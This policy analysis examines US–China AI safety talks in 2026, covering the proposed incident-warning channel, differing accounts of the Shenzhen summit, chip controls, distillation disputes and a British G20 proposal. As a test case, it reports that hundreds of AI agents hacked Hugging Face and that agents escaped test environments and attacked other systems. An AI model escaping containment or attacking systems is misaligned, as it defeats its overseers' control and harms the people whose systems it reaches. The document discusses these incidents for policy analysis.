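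In Xinhua's report on the same dinner, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Shi and Liu (2026) wrote only that the two countries were setting up a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. They mentioned neither the testing exchange nor the channel. The article was short and covered a gala with several speakers, so the omission doesn't prove that China objects to comparing test methods. But the public evidence for that part of the plan comes only from the American side.

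### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting in which Trump also raised farm exports, Iran and oil shipments.

In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account records an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but no agreement specific to AI.

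The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua reported Xi's general call for human control but no agreement on military decisions.

Even Bessent's account leaves the scope uncertain, because he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. The Lima statement was much narrower, but officers could tell that it concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons.

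Trump's remarks add little. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that he and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasises his warning that regulation could hamper innovation. He may want a few joint safeguards while still opposing general regulation.

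Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, although the two governments had scheduled an exchange for November. Bessent had said before the Shenzhen meeting that it would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation, in which AI took up less than an hour, as the exchange.

### What kind of commitments these are

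| Commitment | Public source | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Both presidents | Promise about use |
| Regular dialogue on risks and benefits (2026) | Both governments | Exchange of views |
| AI incident channel (2026) | Both governments | Incident warning |
| Comparing how each side tests models and keeps humans in command (2026) | United States only | Exchange of methods |
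| Humans take part in military decisions (2026) | United States; China refers only to "human control" | Promise about use |

None of these is a capability disclosure or an advance notice of an activity. The dialogue could later include capability briefings, because "risks and benefits" is broad enough to cover them, but it doesn't oblige either government to give one.

The United States and the Soviet Union also started with emergency warnings and only later agreed to announce all their long-range missile launches. That order makes sense for AI too, because warning a rival about an accident may avoid retaliation within hours, while the benefit of a capability briefing is slower and less certain.

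### What the governments have not published

A working channel needs rules that the September statements do not contain:

- **Trigger.** In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November of serious incidents involving a country's own models. The agreed sentence refers only to "incidents".
- **Operator.** The Treasury and a vice-premier negotiated the agreement, but neither government has named the office that would send or receive a warning at three in the morning.
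- **Deadline.** Bessent's word was "promptly". That could mean an hour after discovery or a week.
- **Contents.** Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give.
- **Check.** The published wording gives the recipient no right to ask questions, see records or send an expert.

By contrast, the 1988 launch agreement fixed the contents, deadline and route of each notice. The United States and China may have settled some of these points in private. But companies and network operators would also need to know when to report an incident, and they could not learn this from secret rules.

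### How the channel might have handled the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Reuters reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which agents escaped test environments and attacked other systems. The hack happened two months before the agreement on the channel, but it is a useful test of the terms Bessent has described.

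It is hard to say whether the trigger would have applied. Hugging Face is based in New York, so an American official could have treated the hack as a domestic crime. But developers worldwide, including in China, publish and download models on its site, and an intruder who altered them might reach computers in many countries. Under Bessent's September wording, officials would have had to decide whether that possibility threatened China's national security. His November wording would have made the decision easier, because the incident was serious and involved American models.

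The US government would also have needed to learn of the attack quickly. OpenAI's staff first had to notice it, trace it to their own agents and report it. Even where California's law applies, it allows 15 days for reporting a serious incident, so a prompt warning to China would have depended on OpenAI choosing to report sooner than the law required. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the involvement of private companies was missing from the plan.

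A useful message could have been as short as a statement that an American company had lost control of some agents and that no government had ordered the attack, with a note on which kinds of systems were at risk and when the company expected to shut the agents down. But a warning about a more serious incident reveals more about capability, which makes it more tempting to delay.

Chinese officials could have compared the message with records from their own networks. Those records might have shown that an attack had happened, but not that it was an accident. A government could send the same message to disguise a deliberate operation. The best available evidence might have been whether the attacks stopped when the message had predicted. If they did, the claim of an accident would have become more believable, though a deliberate attacker can also stop on schedule.

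The channel would have been most useful in the first hours, before journalists reported the incident. After that, China could learn what had happened from press reports rather than from an American official.

A case involving an open Chinese model could be harder. If criminals in a third country downloaded the model and used it in an attack, American officials might consider this an incident involving one of China's models. The Chinese government might not know about the attack, because the criminals would be running the model on their own computers. Unless the two governments agree on what "its models" means, American officials could take China's silence as bad faith.

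### Chips, copied models and the American lead

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

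Chip controls would complicate any wider disclosure. If China gave notice of a large training run, American officials could better estimate how many chips the developer had and perhaps where it had obtained them. They could use that information to close a gap in the controls. China would then have lost computing power because it disclosed the run, and would have good reason not to give notice again. An incident warning is safer in this respect because it need not mention chips.

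The two countries also disagree about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation groundless. Bessent and He held talks on AI on 20 September.

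This dispute could obstruct joint testing in particular. A Chinese institute evaluating a closed American model would have to send it thousands of questions and save the answers, which would look much like distillation to the American company. Brookings lists China's access to American models among the issues the two governments need to address, along with chip controls and open-source models.

American leaders also say openly that they want to stay ahead of China. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing AI development in a September essay but also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees this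 "zero sum" attitude as the main problem.

A country can try to stay ahead and still warn a rival about accidents, as Bessent argued. Briefing the rival on internal models is harder to reconcile with staying ahead, because the leading country would usually reveal more than it learned.

### Why the talks could still work

The incident channel needs less trust than the other measures because both countries would want to avoid mistaking an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, even if they agreed on nothing else. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has warned that a rival could easily make this mistake. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that the two sides only have to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. He suggested named contacts, a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures, which would fill several of the gaps in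 the September text.

Keeping chip controls out of the September talks probably helped, much as separating launch notices and yield data from larger treaties helped in 1988. The dialogue has so far continued despite the distillation accusations and a new round of chip controls. This is modest evidence that the separation helped, since both presidents also wanted to extend a trade truce and may have been reluctant to raise tensions.

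Earlier hotlines have a discouraging record. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. A hotline is useless if nobody at the other end has permission to answer. The two governments could reduce this risk by exchanging test messages on ordinary days. Routine launch notices gave the American and Russian centres similar regular practice.

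A change of leader in either country could also disrupt the talks. Xi and Trump present the improvement in relations as a personal achievement, and in Shenzhen Trump said there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The Geneva talks ended when Biden left office, and in early September Xiao noted that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the new emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship more durable.

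### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants an agreement that extends beyond the United States and China. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that it would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes both countries, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four subjects: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

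Human oversight should be the easiest to agree on, at least in general terms, because Xi already calls for human control and Bessent says Trump accepts it for military decisions. Disclosing incidents could extend the US-China channel to other countries, which might be valuable if an escaped agent attacked computers in a country that neither power had thought to warn.

The US–China agreement lacks independent checks, which would be a useful addition but are also the most likely to fail. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Kratsios has rejected what he calls "a globalist scheme of control". Britain could try to make the checks voluntary, or limit them to models that developers have already released. Voluntary checks would change little for American companies, which already let British testers examine some of their models. They would be a bigger change for China, whose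 developers have no comparable arrangement with a foreign institute.
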